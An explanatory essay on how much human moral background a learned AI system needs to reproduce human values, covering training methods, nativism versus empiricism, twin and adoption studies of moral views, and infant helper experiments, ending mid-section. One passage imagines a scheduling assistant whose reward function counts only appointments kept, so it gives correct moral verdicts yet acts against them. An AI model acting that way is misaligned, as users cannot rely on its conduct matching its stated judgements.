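# How much human moral background a learned system needs to reproduce human values

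## The question, and what counts as moral background

Moral judgement is the capacity to find acts, people and arrangements right or wrong, good or bad, fair or unfair. How much of it is inborn is part of an old dispute about the sources of human knowledge, which Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, traces back to Plato and Aristotle. The dispute now has practical importance for engineers who build machines that learn from examples. People ask these machines what they ought to do, and the engineers want the answers to resemble those that people would give. To decide what to build into a machine and what to leave to its data, they need to know how much of human judgement rests on things people have before they meet a given case.

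W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, described a case that shows how much moral background a learned system might need. Someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could bring relief to the victims of an accident by breaking the promise. Ross thought that breaking it was plainly justified. He also thought that the promise still counts for something, and that if keeping it and breaking it would do equal good, one should keep it.

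Simple rules reproduce ordinary moral judgement poorly. Ross read Kant as holding that the duty to keep a promise never gives way to the duty to relieve distress, and a machine with that rule would keep a promise rather than help accident victims. On G. E. Moore's theory, the only duty is to produce the most good, and a machine with that rule would break a promise to a friend whenever doing so benefited a stranger slightly more. Ordinary judgement, as Ross described it, puts promises first unless breaking one would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial. Ross knew of no principle for drawing that line, and compared drawing it to judging the beauty of a poem.

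Moral background is everything a learner brings to a new case that shapes its verdict. An ordinary adult who gets this case right probably finds other people's suffering unpleasant to witness. She has innate drives, which are reward signals her brain has without learning them, such as pain being bad. She can also generalise. Ross supposed that people first see that it is right to keep this promise and that one, and only later grasp the general principle, much as a child gets from pairs of matches to two and two making four. Her parents scolded her for breaking promises, and her culture gave her the practice of promising and some idea of what strangers may expect of one another. She also knows that bleeding is urgent and that half an hour's wait in a café does a friend no harm. Such facts count as moral background because someone without them would get the case wrong.

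### What a machine can have

Most of the machines in question are neural networks. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so that the next output is a little better. What the network learns is stored in these weights, not in rules written by hand. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of networks that process images, lists what the designer specifies: the architecture (how the units are arranged and connected), the learning rule (how the weights change) and the objective function (the goal of those changes). The designer also chooses the data.

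A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "I had promised to meet him, but there was an accident, so I stopped to help." Given the words up to "so I", the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the learning rule then adjusts the weights to make "stopped" more probable after those words. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns a great deal about what people do and what other people think of it. Because the objective is only prediction, a callous sentence trains the network in the same way as a kind one, which is one reason developers filter harmful material out of the text beforehand.

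Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples or ratings to change how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

Ratings of this kind serve as a reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes a learning system reinforces. The function usually outputs a single number. The system tries different actions and gradually changes to increase its total reward over the long run. It also learns to estimate which situations lead to reward later, so it can come to favour things that bring no reward in themselves. For example, a robot might receive 1 for each appointment it keeps and 10 for each accident victim it helps. With enough practice, it will leave a friend waiting in order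 to help a victim, although nobody has told it to. But whoever chose 1 and 10 has already done the weighing that Ross thought no principle could do. If human raters supply the reward, they do this weighing case by case, without having to explain how.

So each thing on the human side has a rough counterpart in a machine:

| What a person has | The nearest thing in a machine |
|---|---|
| Evolved brain structure and dispositions | Architecture, and any weights set before training |
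| Ways of learning | Learning rule |
| Innate drives | Reward function or other objective |
| Correction by parents and teachers | Worked examples and ratings |
| Culture | The body of text or other data |

### Where the pairing is loose

People seem to use all the kinds of learning that machines use, though the comparison is harder to make in detail. The Gureckis Lab's teaching material on reinforcement learning lists picking up patterns by watching, taking correction from parents and teachers, and learning from reward, as when a good meal makes a person want another.

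Evolution is the worst match for the training of a neural network, because it acts on genes, the genes specify a brain that learns, and experience then shapes what that brain knows and wants. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as optimisation on two levels. The genome has no direct access to what a person has learned, so evolution can influence human values only indirectly. Gradient descent, the usual learning rule for neural networks, changes the learner itself, as a lifetime's experience does. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argued that evolution mostly searched for a good learning algorithm, including its architecture and reward function. On that view, evolution would correspond to the engineer's design work. Byrnes noted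 that another school, which includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives learning within a lifetime much less importance.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares pretraining to evolution. Evolution compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, much as pretraining compresses a mass of human text into weights, and the counterpart of a person's learning is what happens when someone uses the finished model. What a language model brings to each conversation is therefore an enormous inborn endowment in Buckman's comparison and an enormous education in Byrnes's. The choice between them may not matter much for the question of what the model needs to judge as people do, since both the endowment and the education would be moral background.

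Drives and reward functions also match only in part. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), which differ between brain areas and change as a person develops. If that's right, a single fixed reward function is a poor model of a child's drives.

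Culture is a better analogue for training data. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay about AI risk, says that culture lets each generation pass on part of what it learned, in effect giving the next generation better training data. But children learn from more than text. They depend on adults for far longer than young chimpanzees or gorillas do, and Cain notes that a common explanation is that this frees them to learn. A language model in pretraining depends on nobody. A child who breaks a promise has to face the friend, while the model is trained on descriptions of other people's broken promises. There are more of these than any child could read, but most of the writers left out what they assumed every reader knew. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that current systems are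 trained to imitate human text and solve artificial problems, not in the hunter-gatherer bands where love and friendship evolved and people had to get along.

### Nativism and empiricism

Moral nativism is the view that some specifically moral capacities or principles are not learned. Its main argument, adapted from the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument about language, is that children end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them, so some of that knowledge must be innate. *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) defends the moral version against the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Experience might be enough to teach children orders like "share your toys", but on this account even young children's moral competence is much more complex than a list of orders.

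Moral empiricism is the view that general learning abilities and experience are enough for people to acquire morality. Prinz argues for it in *Is Morality Innate?*. He grants that morality depends on biological predispositions, but denies that any of them amounts to a moral faculty. He counts a trait as innate if it comes from psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. Starlings have to learn their songs, but the songs have an innate basis because starlings learn them with a system that evolved for that purpose. A pigeon that plays a toy piano, by contrast, learned to do so through ordinary conditioning. Fleas in a flea circus toss a ball because its coating repels them, so the trick relies on an aversion that evolved for something else. Prinz thinks morality is a by-product, like the pigeon's piano playing and the fleas' ball tossing.

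Empiricism and nativism each face a difficulty. Cain points out that good and bad are abstract, and it's hard to see how anyone could build such concepts from sensory experience. Nativists have to explain how people can live in such different ways, from the Arctic to the modern city, when a mind made of fixed modules seems too rigid for that. Many positions between the two are tenable. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that what is innate may be largely learning mechanisms rather than specific knowledge. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence for a moral grammar like the one Chomsky proposed for language, but they take how easily people learn moral rules as a sign that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

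Neither view, if true of people, settles what a machine needs. The nativist argument rests on how little evidence children have. A language model has advice columns, court judgments, novels and all of Ross's work to learn from, so it might not need inborn moral principles even if children do. Empiricism, meanwhile, could require more of a machine than it seems to. Prinz holds that moral norms rest on emotions such as guilt and anger, so on his account a general learner with nothing like these emotions would lack what makes a norm moral.

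### Four standards

A machine could reproduce human values in at least four senses. It could match people's average verdicts on familiar cases, match the verdicts of a particular group or person, judge new cases as people would, or act on the verdicts. These may require different moral background, and a claim that machines have or lack human values is hard to assess without knowing which sense is meant.

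Matching people's average answers on familiar cases is the least demanding standard. If 90 people in 100 say that Ross's promise-breaker did right, a machine that gives the same answer meets it. In principle, a long enough table of cases and answers would be enough, with no drives and hardly any way of learning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to perfectly predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A system that could do that would also reproduce the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison shows that matching people and judging well are separate achievements, though it doesn't count against prediction as an aim. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly argues that learning from people's choices can't by itself make a machine ethical, because people can be mistaken.

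An average also hides disagreement. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a machine that always sides with the majority is wrong about 40 percent of them. To match a particular group or person, it needs information about them and a way to distinguish them from everyone else. Someone must also choose whom to match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* asks whether the data should include everyone's behaviour or exclude that of, say, sociopaths and fundamentalists, and no amount of data can answer that. The machine does not need whatever made the people differ. Even if some of the variation in moral views is heritable, meaning that it is associated with genetic differences within a population, a machine can use evidence of a person's views to reproduce them without any equivalent of that person's genes.

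Built-in background should matter most in new cases, because past verdicts never determine the next one. "Break a promise if someone is badly hurt" and "break a promise if someone is badly hurt nearby" give the same verdict on every roadside accident, but different verdicts when the victim is a thousand miles away. To judge a new case, the learner has to treat some similarities between cases as important and ignore others. If people share much of this sense of what matters, by nature or upbringing, they'll tend to judge new cases alike, and a machine without it may judge them differently even after agreeing with people on every earlier case. But the machine might learn which similarities matter from a very large body of text.

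Testing whether a learned system has reproduced human values takes some care. In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed ways to do it, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Language models have in effect memorised the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so the tests need unfamiliar questions. They should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise doubt that existing evaluations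 capture the reasoning needed in real use.

People sometimes know that they ought to stop at the accident and drive on anyway, so someone can give a moral verdict without having the moral motivation to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats the ability to be moved by judgements about how people ought to act as the most basic thing that an evolutionary account of morality would have to explain. A scheduling assistant could likewise answer Ross's question correctly whenever someone asked it, and still hold its user to every appointment because its reward function counts only appointments kept. More text about promises might improve its answers without changing its conduct.

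*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes testing whether an agent behaves morally regardless of what it stands to lose. The test doesn't assume that the behaviour is learned or that it is built in, so people and machines can both take it. To pass, a machine would need something that makes it act on its moral judgements. Training that rewards good conduct might be enough. It's also possible that only a creature with drives something like ours would keep acting on its judgements under pressure, in which case acting on human values would take much more background than stating them.

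## What twin and adoption studies say about differences in moral views

Two people may weigh the promise and the accident victims in Ross's case differently, and part of that difference may be associated with differences in their genes. Behaviour geneticists try to estimate heritability, which is the share of the differences across a whole population that is associated with genetic differences.

Steven Byrnes, in the essay *Heritability*, explains heritability by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now and height somewhat less, but native languages would vary just as much. So worldwide heritability is high for eye colour, medium for height and zero for native language. Even traits that don't look biological can be heritable, such as divorce, probably because genes affect people's personalities and looks, and these affect their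 marriages.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Both kinds usually grow up together in the same home. If identical twins agree more in their moral views than fraternal twins do, genes are the most likely reason.

Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins to rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong it is to break a promise to help a stranger. They then calculate the correlation between the two twins' ratings, separately for identical (monozygotic) pairs, rMZ, and fraternal (dizygotic) pairs, rDZ. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's rating predicts the other's perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it at all.

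The usual model divides the variance of the ratings, or how widely they spread, into three shares that sum to 1. A is the share due to genes, assuming that the effects of different genes add up. C, for "common", is the share due to the shared environment, meaning the non-genetic influences that make people from the same family more alike. E is the share due to the non-shared environment, meaning everything non-genetic that makes people from the same family differ, including measurement error.

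Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. Therefore:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves ½A, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

If the ratings correlate at 0.48 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, A is 0.46, C is 0.02 and E is 0.52. Nearly half of the variance is associated with genetic differences, and growing up in the same family makes almost no difference. If the correlations are instead 0.60 and 0.45, A falls to 0.30, C rises to 0.30 and E falls to 0.40. Identical twins agree more than in the first case, but heritability is lower because the gap between identical and fraternal twins is smaller.

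Most results for adults in rich countries look like the first case. *Heritability* summarizes them as about half additive genes, about half non-shared environment and very little shared environment, though it calls this a gross simplification. Much of the non-shared environment is hard to identify. It includes a person's mood on the day of the test and luck, such as meeting a friend who leads to a job or a spouse. Researchers have also looked for effects of measurable differences between siblings, such as birth order or having different teachers, and have mostly found none distinguishable from zero.

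### What the formulas assume

The twin method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins merely because they are identical. Parents who know their twins are identical might dress them alike and expect the same behaviour from both. If that made the twins' moral views more alike, rMZ would rise and the formulas would count the rise as genetic. An increase of 0.05 in rMZ adds 0.10 to A and takes 0.05 from each of C and E.

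Similar treatment doesn't always break this assumption. Suppose strong-willed children provoke strict parenting, which makes them resent authority as adults. Identical twins would then receive more similar parenting than fraternal twins, because they are more alike in temperament. As *Heritability* points out about a similar case, this effect belongs in A. Heritability covers every route from genes to a trait, including routes through other people.

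Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal, and tests on such families generally support the equal-environments assumption. Littvay tested the assumption for political attitudes in *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption violation?* by checking whether twins had shared a bedroom, friends or classes, or dressed alike. Violations were significant at the 5 percent level in 5 percent of the models, about what chance would produce, and their effects on heritability had no clear direction. *Heritability* quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who still advises some scepticism and recommends against obsessing over the second decimal place.

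The method also assumes that people choose their partners at random with respect to the trait. If people with strict moral views tend to have children with each other, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants. This raises rDZ, so A comes out too low and C too high. Suppose the true shares are 0.50 for A and zero for C, but fraternal twins share 60 percent of the relevant genetic influence. The correlations would be 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, and the formulas would give 0.40 for A and 0.10 for C. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report that partners resemble each other strongly in politics and religiosity but barely in personality. The error is therefore likely to be larger for moral and political views than for personality.

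Gene variants that matter only in combination cause the opposite error, because identical twins share every combination while fraternal twins share few of them. Suppose that 30 percent of the variance comes from additive genetic effects, 20 percent from combinations and 10 percent from upbringing. Identical twins would correlate at 0.60. If fraternal twins share a quarter of the combination effects, they would correlate at 0.30, with 0.15 from additive effects, 0.10 from upbringing and 0.05 from combinations. The formulas would then put A at 0.60 and C at zero, even though upbringing accounts for 10 percent of the variance. A low C from a simple twin study is therefore weaker evidence that upbringing has little effect than it appears to be.

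Genes may also have different effects in different homes. A child inclined to conform may take on strict or relaxed morals, depending on the parents, and the formulas count this interaction between genes and home as genetic. *Heritability* mentions a study of adoptees' education that found no such interaction. Moral views could still show one, since children pick them up partly by conforming.

### Conflicting results for moral views

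Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, according to which people's moral judgements come from intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and sanctity. Its main author, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, thinks these intuitions have an innate basis and expects differences in them to be partly heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) tested this with Australian twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*. They found little evidence of heritability, and people's scores changed a good deal in about two years.

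In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt replied that Smith's team had hardly measured the foundations at all. In the first round, around 2008, the team used ten questions, two for each foundation. Haidt's group had dropped three of the ten from its own questionnaire because they worked badly. Using data from 28,596 people who had answered a longer version, Haidt compared the reliability of the scales, meaning how closely the answers to the questions on each scale agree. Reliability averaged 0.74 with six questions per foundation, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with the two that Smith's team used.

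Smith's team had defended its two-question scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-question scales. But the four-question scales included the same two questions, and that overlap alone can produce a high correlation. When Haidt filled four columns with random numbers, the average of the first two columns correlated at 0.744 with the average of all four.

Twin models count measurement error as part of E, the nonshared environment, so an unreliable scale lowers the estimate of heritability. If half of the true variance in concern for fairness were genetic, a scale with a reliability of 0.53 would lower the estimate from 0.50 to about 0.27, which still leaves a genetic effect to detect.

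Smith and Hatemi, two members of the original team, later reanalysed the data in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020). They tried to make the foundations look heritable, for instance by excluding every question on which fraternal twins agreed at least as much as identical twins. Their heritability estimates were still only 0.12 to 0.14 with ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 with twenty, and models without any genetic influence fitted equally well. Dividing by Haidt's reliabilities would raise these figures to roughly a quarter and a third. Haidt was right that the questionnaire was poor, but this probably doesn't fully explain the low estimates, since they stayed low despite Smith and Hatemi's attempts to raise them.

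Smith and Hatemi got a different answer when they changed the test to moral dilemmas that ask whether to kill one person to save several. They found consistent and statistically significant heritability in responses to these dilemmas. Researchers often use such dilemmas to test the theory that quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning in moral judgement.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) found high heritability for moral foundations in two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total, reported in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*. Heritability was 49 percent for the "individualising" domain, which covers harm and fairness, and 66 percent for the "binding" domain, which covers loyalty, authority and sanctity.

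These estimates measure something slightly different from Smith and Hatemi's. Zakharin and Bates estimated the heritability of underlying traits inferred from many answers together. This removes most of the noise specific to single questions, so the heritability comes out higher than it would for an ordinary score. A year earlier, in *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), they had also found that the questionnaire's five foundations fit the answers of 11,496 participants poorly. Loyalty, for example, split into loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country. Researchers still disagree about how many foundations there are, which makes it hard to say how heritable any one of them is.

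Bates has also studied something close to the disagreement between Ross and Moore. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes the results for 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. The twins answered a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever produces the most well-being. Heritability was 58 percent for impartial beneficence, which means caring about everyone's well-being equally, and 42 percent for instrumental harm, which means being willing to hurt some people for a greater good. Shared environment had little effect on either.

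The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, so someone whose genes incline them to care about strangers isn't especially likely to approve of sacrificing one person for five. This complicates the earlier result on dilemmas. Smith and Hatemi note research showing that answers to sacrifice dilemmas have little to do with people's other utilitarian beliefs, so their own dilemmas may have measured something narrower than moral judgement in general, perhaps squeamishness about doing harm.

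In a Norwegian study, *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022) measured how readily people see injustice. They gave eight questions to 312 pairs of identical twins and 298 pairs of fraternal twins, with an average age of 65. The questions covered injustice that a person suffers, observes, profits from or commits. The answers pointed to two underlying traits. One, with a heritability of 45 percent, makes people more sensitive to injustice of every kind. The other, with a heritability of 69 percent, makes them more sensitive when they are the victims and less inclined to see themselves as perpetrators.

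The second trait shows that a heritable difference in moral judgement may have little to do with moral principles. People with a lot of this trait can share other people's views about what counts as fair, but they apply those views more strictly when they stand to gain. To imitate them faithfully, a machine would have to know whose interests it was meant to favour.

Twin studies of values more broadly give similar results. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of human values, such as caring for others or keeping to tradition, in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. Shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and non-shared environment contributed to every value. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. Leaving out the nonsignificant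 estimates, which tend to be low, makes values look somewhat more heritable than they are.

Differences in moral views are probably about as heritable as most psychological differences, for which Eftedal and colleagues give a usual range of 30 to 60 percent. No single estimate is very reliable, because using a different questionnaire or statistical model can change it from a quarter to two thirds.

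### Where parents seem to matter

Adoption studies test the effect of upbringing more directly. Children adopted by non-relatives share a home with their adoptive parents but no family genes, so if they resemble those parents in some view, upbringing is the natural explanation, unless the agency matched children to homes. Adoption studies also avoid a problem with twin studies, in which combinations of genes can hide the effect of upbringing.

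In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021), Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 and had presumably had time to move away from their parents' opinions. For most of the seven attitudes measured, both parents had influenced their children genetically and by other means. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment that parents provide mattered most for egalitarianism and general political orientation.

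This counts against taking the low C in twin studies to mean that parents don't shape their children's values. The conflict may come partly from the twin formulas, but it also seems to depend on which traits are studied. *Heritability* reports that adoption studies, which don't rely on the same assumption about additive genes, often find no lasting effect of the home on adult traits. Parents may have little lasting effect on how anxious or outgoing a child is and still teach her that large inequalities are unjust.

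A large German study suggests that even among political attitudes, the home influences some much more than others. Petrova (2026) reports in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* that Kandler, Instinske and Bell collected answers from more than 5,000 people in 1,440 families, including twins, their parents and their other siblings. The parents' answers let the researchers account for people's tendency to marry others like themselves. Genes explained about the same share of the differences in authoritarianism, a preference for convention and obedience, as in social dominance, a preference for hierarchy between groups. The home mattered a good deal for authoritarianism but hardly at all for social dominance.

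The researchers' explanation is that household rules are about obedience and tradition, whereas a family rarely has to decide which group in society should dominate. That seems plausible. If it's right, parents would most influence the moral views they have reason to enforce at home, which could well include views on promise-keeping.

Authoritarian parents also tend to give their children both genes and a home that favor authoritarianism, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The effect of the environment that twins share with each other was almost absent in 15-year-olds but substantial in 21- and 27-year-olds, although the researchers had expected it to fade with age. This may be because young adults talk politics with their friends and their twin. Many of the differences between age groups weren't statistically significant, so the change with age needs confirmation.

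### The gap between twin studies and DNA

In twin studies, researchers infer genetic influence from the resemblance between relatives. In a genome-wide association study, they instead examine the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at places where it commonly varies by a single letter, and test whether each variant goes with a slightly higher or lower score on some trait. They can then estimate how much of the variance in that trait all these common variants explain together.

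The largest such study of personality, led by Ted Schwaba of Michigan State University, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. It combined 46 groups of participants who had given DNA samples and filled in questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience (Michigan State University, 2026). According to HealthDay's *Thousands Of Gene Variants Contribute To Your Personality, Study Finds* (2026), sample sizes ran from 611,000 to more than 1.1 million people, and the team identified 1,260 gene variants. Each has a tiny effect, and common variants together explained only 5 to 9 percent of the differences in personality.

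Twin studies put the heritability of the same traits at 30 to 60 percent. Several things could explain the gap between these figures and the DNA-based estimates. Schwaba and colleagues point out that the DNA method misses rare variants and effects that depend on combinations of genes. Very large studies also tend to use short, unreliable questionnaires. If these were the main reasons, the twin figures could be about right. For height, most of a similar gap closed as methods improved.

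Michel Nivard, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, suggests in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genes. If identical twins do this more than fraternal twins, twin studies' estimate of A is too high.

*Heritability* instead attributes most of the gap for personality to combinations of genes. This would explain why identical twins are often more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins, which additive effects alone can't produce, but Nivard's suggestion would explain it too. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that put the heritability of personality at about 40 percent, with higher estimates from twin studies than from family or adoption studies. Both explanations predict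 this difference, so comparing kinds of study doesn't decide between them either. In both cases, the simple twin formula overstates the additive genetic part and may understate the effect of the home.

The small genetic effects appear to be real. Chance determines which variants a child gets from each parent, so differences between siblings are a natural experiment. The variants predict personality about as well when researchers compare siblings as when they compare unrelated people. Differences between families in wealth or culture therefore can't be producing most of the association.

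The study was about personality, not moral views. The closest trait it covered was agreeableness, which includes compassion and trust. Agreeableness was also the trait whose genetic associations varied most between groups of people. Schwaba and colleagues suggest, as a hypothetical example, that genes that make people sarcastic might make them seem disagreeable in the United States but less so in Britain. Genetic associations with moral traits could vary in the same way, since what counts as considerate behaviour depends on local custom.

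### What heritability leaves out

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is due to genetic differences between people, so a heritability of 50 percent does not mean that half of morality is inborn. For example, few traits depend more on genes than the number of arms people have, yet its heritability is low, as *Heritability* explains. Almost everyone has two arms, and most of the exceptions are due to accidents, so the number would vary nearly as much if everyone had the same DNA.

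A moral disposition that everyone shares would be just as hard for twin studies to detect. If evolution had given everyone the same strong aversion to watching others suffer, there would be no differences in it to attribute to genes, however much it shaped people's judgements. Twin studies would also miss anything that every parent teaches. If all families punished lying equally, this would add nothing to C, and the shared environment would look unimportant even if no child could learn honesty without it.

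Twin studies don't explain why a population's average moral rating is where it is. A person's rating of an act can be written as m + d, where m is the population average and d is that person's departure from it. Twin studies use correlations and variances, which depend only on d. If everyone in the country came to rate promise-breaking two points worse, m would rise by two, but the estimated genetic and environmental contributions (A, C and E) would stay the same.

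Heritability also depends on the population and its circumstances. The heritability of height is probably lower in countries where many people are malnourished, because food then accounts for more of the differences in height. Twins nearly always grow up in the same society, so the estimates don't include differences between societies.

We also can't tell from heritability how genes have their effect. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises red-haired children, starves them and keeps them from learning. Genes for red hair would be correlated with low IQ scores there, even though they don't affect the brain. Genes might likewise affect moral views indirectly, by making people more anxious, better at school or more inclined to agree with their friends. Such effects are compatible with Prinz's view that morality is a by-product of other capacities, and also with an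 innate moral faculty that varies a little from person to person. So the heritability of moral views can't settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists, although the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has used heritability to argue against shard theory, the theory that people build up their values through learning.

For a machine, the shared part of people's moral views (m) is a larger problem than the differences between individuals (d). Every twin in these studies had a human brain and a human childhood, and so already had whatever keeps most people's answers within the usual range. A neural network has neither m nor d before training. Its designers have to supply the shared part through its data, reward function or architecture, and they can't infer from a heritability of 20 or 60 percent how much that will take or which of the three would work best. Even if heritability were zero, people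 might still depend on an elaborate innate endowment that is the same in everyone.

The results are more useful for the narrower task of matching a particular person's moral views. The correlation between identical twins shows how much genes and a common home explain together. If it is about 0.5, a system with complete information about a person's DNA and family would still leave about half of the differences in people's answers unexplained, though some of that half is noise in the questionnaires.

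The evidence also comes almost entirely from self-reports. Twins reported how wrong something seemed, how angry an injustice made them, or whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Hardly any of this tests moral motivation, and differences in whether people act on their moral judgments could have quite different causes from differences in the judgments themselves.

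## What infants and children bring to moral learning

Researchers can look for the shared moral dispositions that twin studies miss by studying babies, who have had little time to learn from anybody.

### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Babies aged 6 and 10 months watched a character repeatedly try and fail to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. The researchers repeated the scenes until the babies' attention dropped (habituation), then let each baby reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to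 dislike hindering.

The characters had never done anything to or for the babies, so the babies' choice did not depend on how they themselves had been treated. The science journalist Jason G. Goldman quotes the researchers' argument that the choice had one crucial component of a real moral judgement because the babies made it as unaffected third parties.

Later experiments suggested that babies make finer distinctions. They preferred characters who helped on purpose to those who helped by accident, and they favoured a character who punished a hinderer over one who was nice to it. Some psychologists concluded that humans have an "innate moral core". But attempts to repeat the basic finding gave mixed results. In one careful attempt, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. The experiment used animated videos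 that Hamlin's laboratory had supplied. Hamlin also watched recordings of the pilot sessions and suggested changes, and the experiment proper began only once she was satisfied with the procedure.

This replication differed from the original in that the infants were older, they watched videos instead of live puppets, and they saw a fixed number of scenes, whether or not their interest had dropped. Still, Hamlin's own laboratory had obtained 23 helper choices out of 32 with the same videos and a similar procedure, although two younger groups there showed no clear preference. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which 64 percent of infants, on average, chose the kinder character. The figure was 77 percent when the characters gave or took things and 63 percent when they helped or hindered. Hamlin and her collaborators tended to find larger effects than independent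 laboratories did, and according to the meta-analysis, some negative results had probably gone unpublished.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same study together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, reports the network's fourth project. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and kept the data from 567. In the social condition, 49.34 percent of the babies chose the helper. In a nonsocial condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed it up the hill. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

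If roughly half of the 567 babies were in the social condition, sampling error is about six percentage points either way. A true preference of 63 percent would very probably have shown up, and one as strong as the original (26 of 28 babies) almost certainly would have. So the 2007 figure can't be an accurate general description of how babies of this age respond to such scenes. This doesn't mean that babies are indifferent to helping. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), by a co-author of the replication, points out that all those babies watched a single set of videos, which may have been too fast for them. In the first ManyBabies project, the size of the effect depended considerably on the procedure and seemed to depend less on which babies were tested.

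The same post concedes that this is a weak defence. Many experts had worked together to design videos that would bring out the preference. If the preference is real and they still failed, nobody knows how to elicit it reliably.

A different story has since worked better. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies a puppet bear that dropped its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. The babies watched at home over a video call. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the one that had returned the ball. But in a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, and only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the researchers found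 no sign of a preference. Parents and siblings are much less consistent than these rabbits, so it's unclear how much a baby could use such a preference at home.

Hamlin has also had trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online, and discusses this in a podcast interview (*It's Innate*, Episode 32). It is unclear why video calls would work better than laboratory testing.

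### Five-day-old babies

Six-month-olds have already had months of help from other people, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Hamlin was again a co-author. Newborns can't reach for things, so the researchers measured where they looked.

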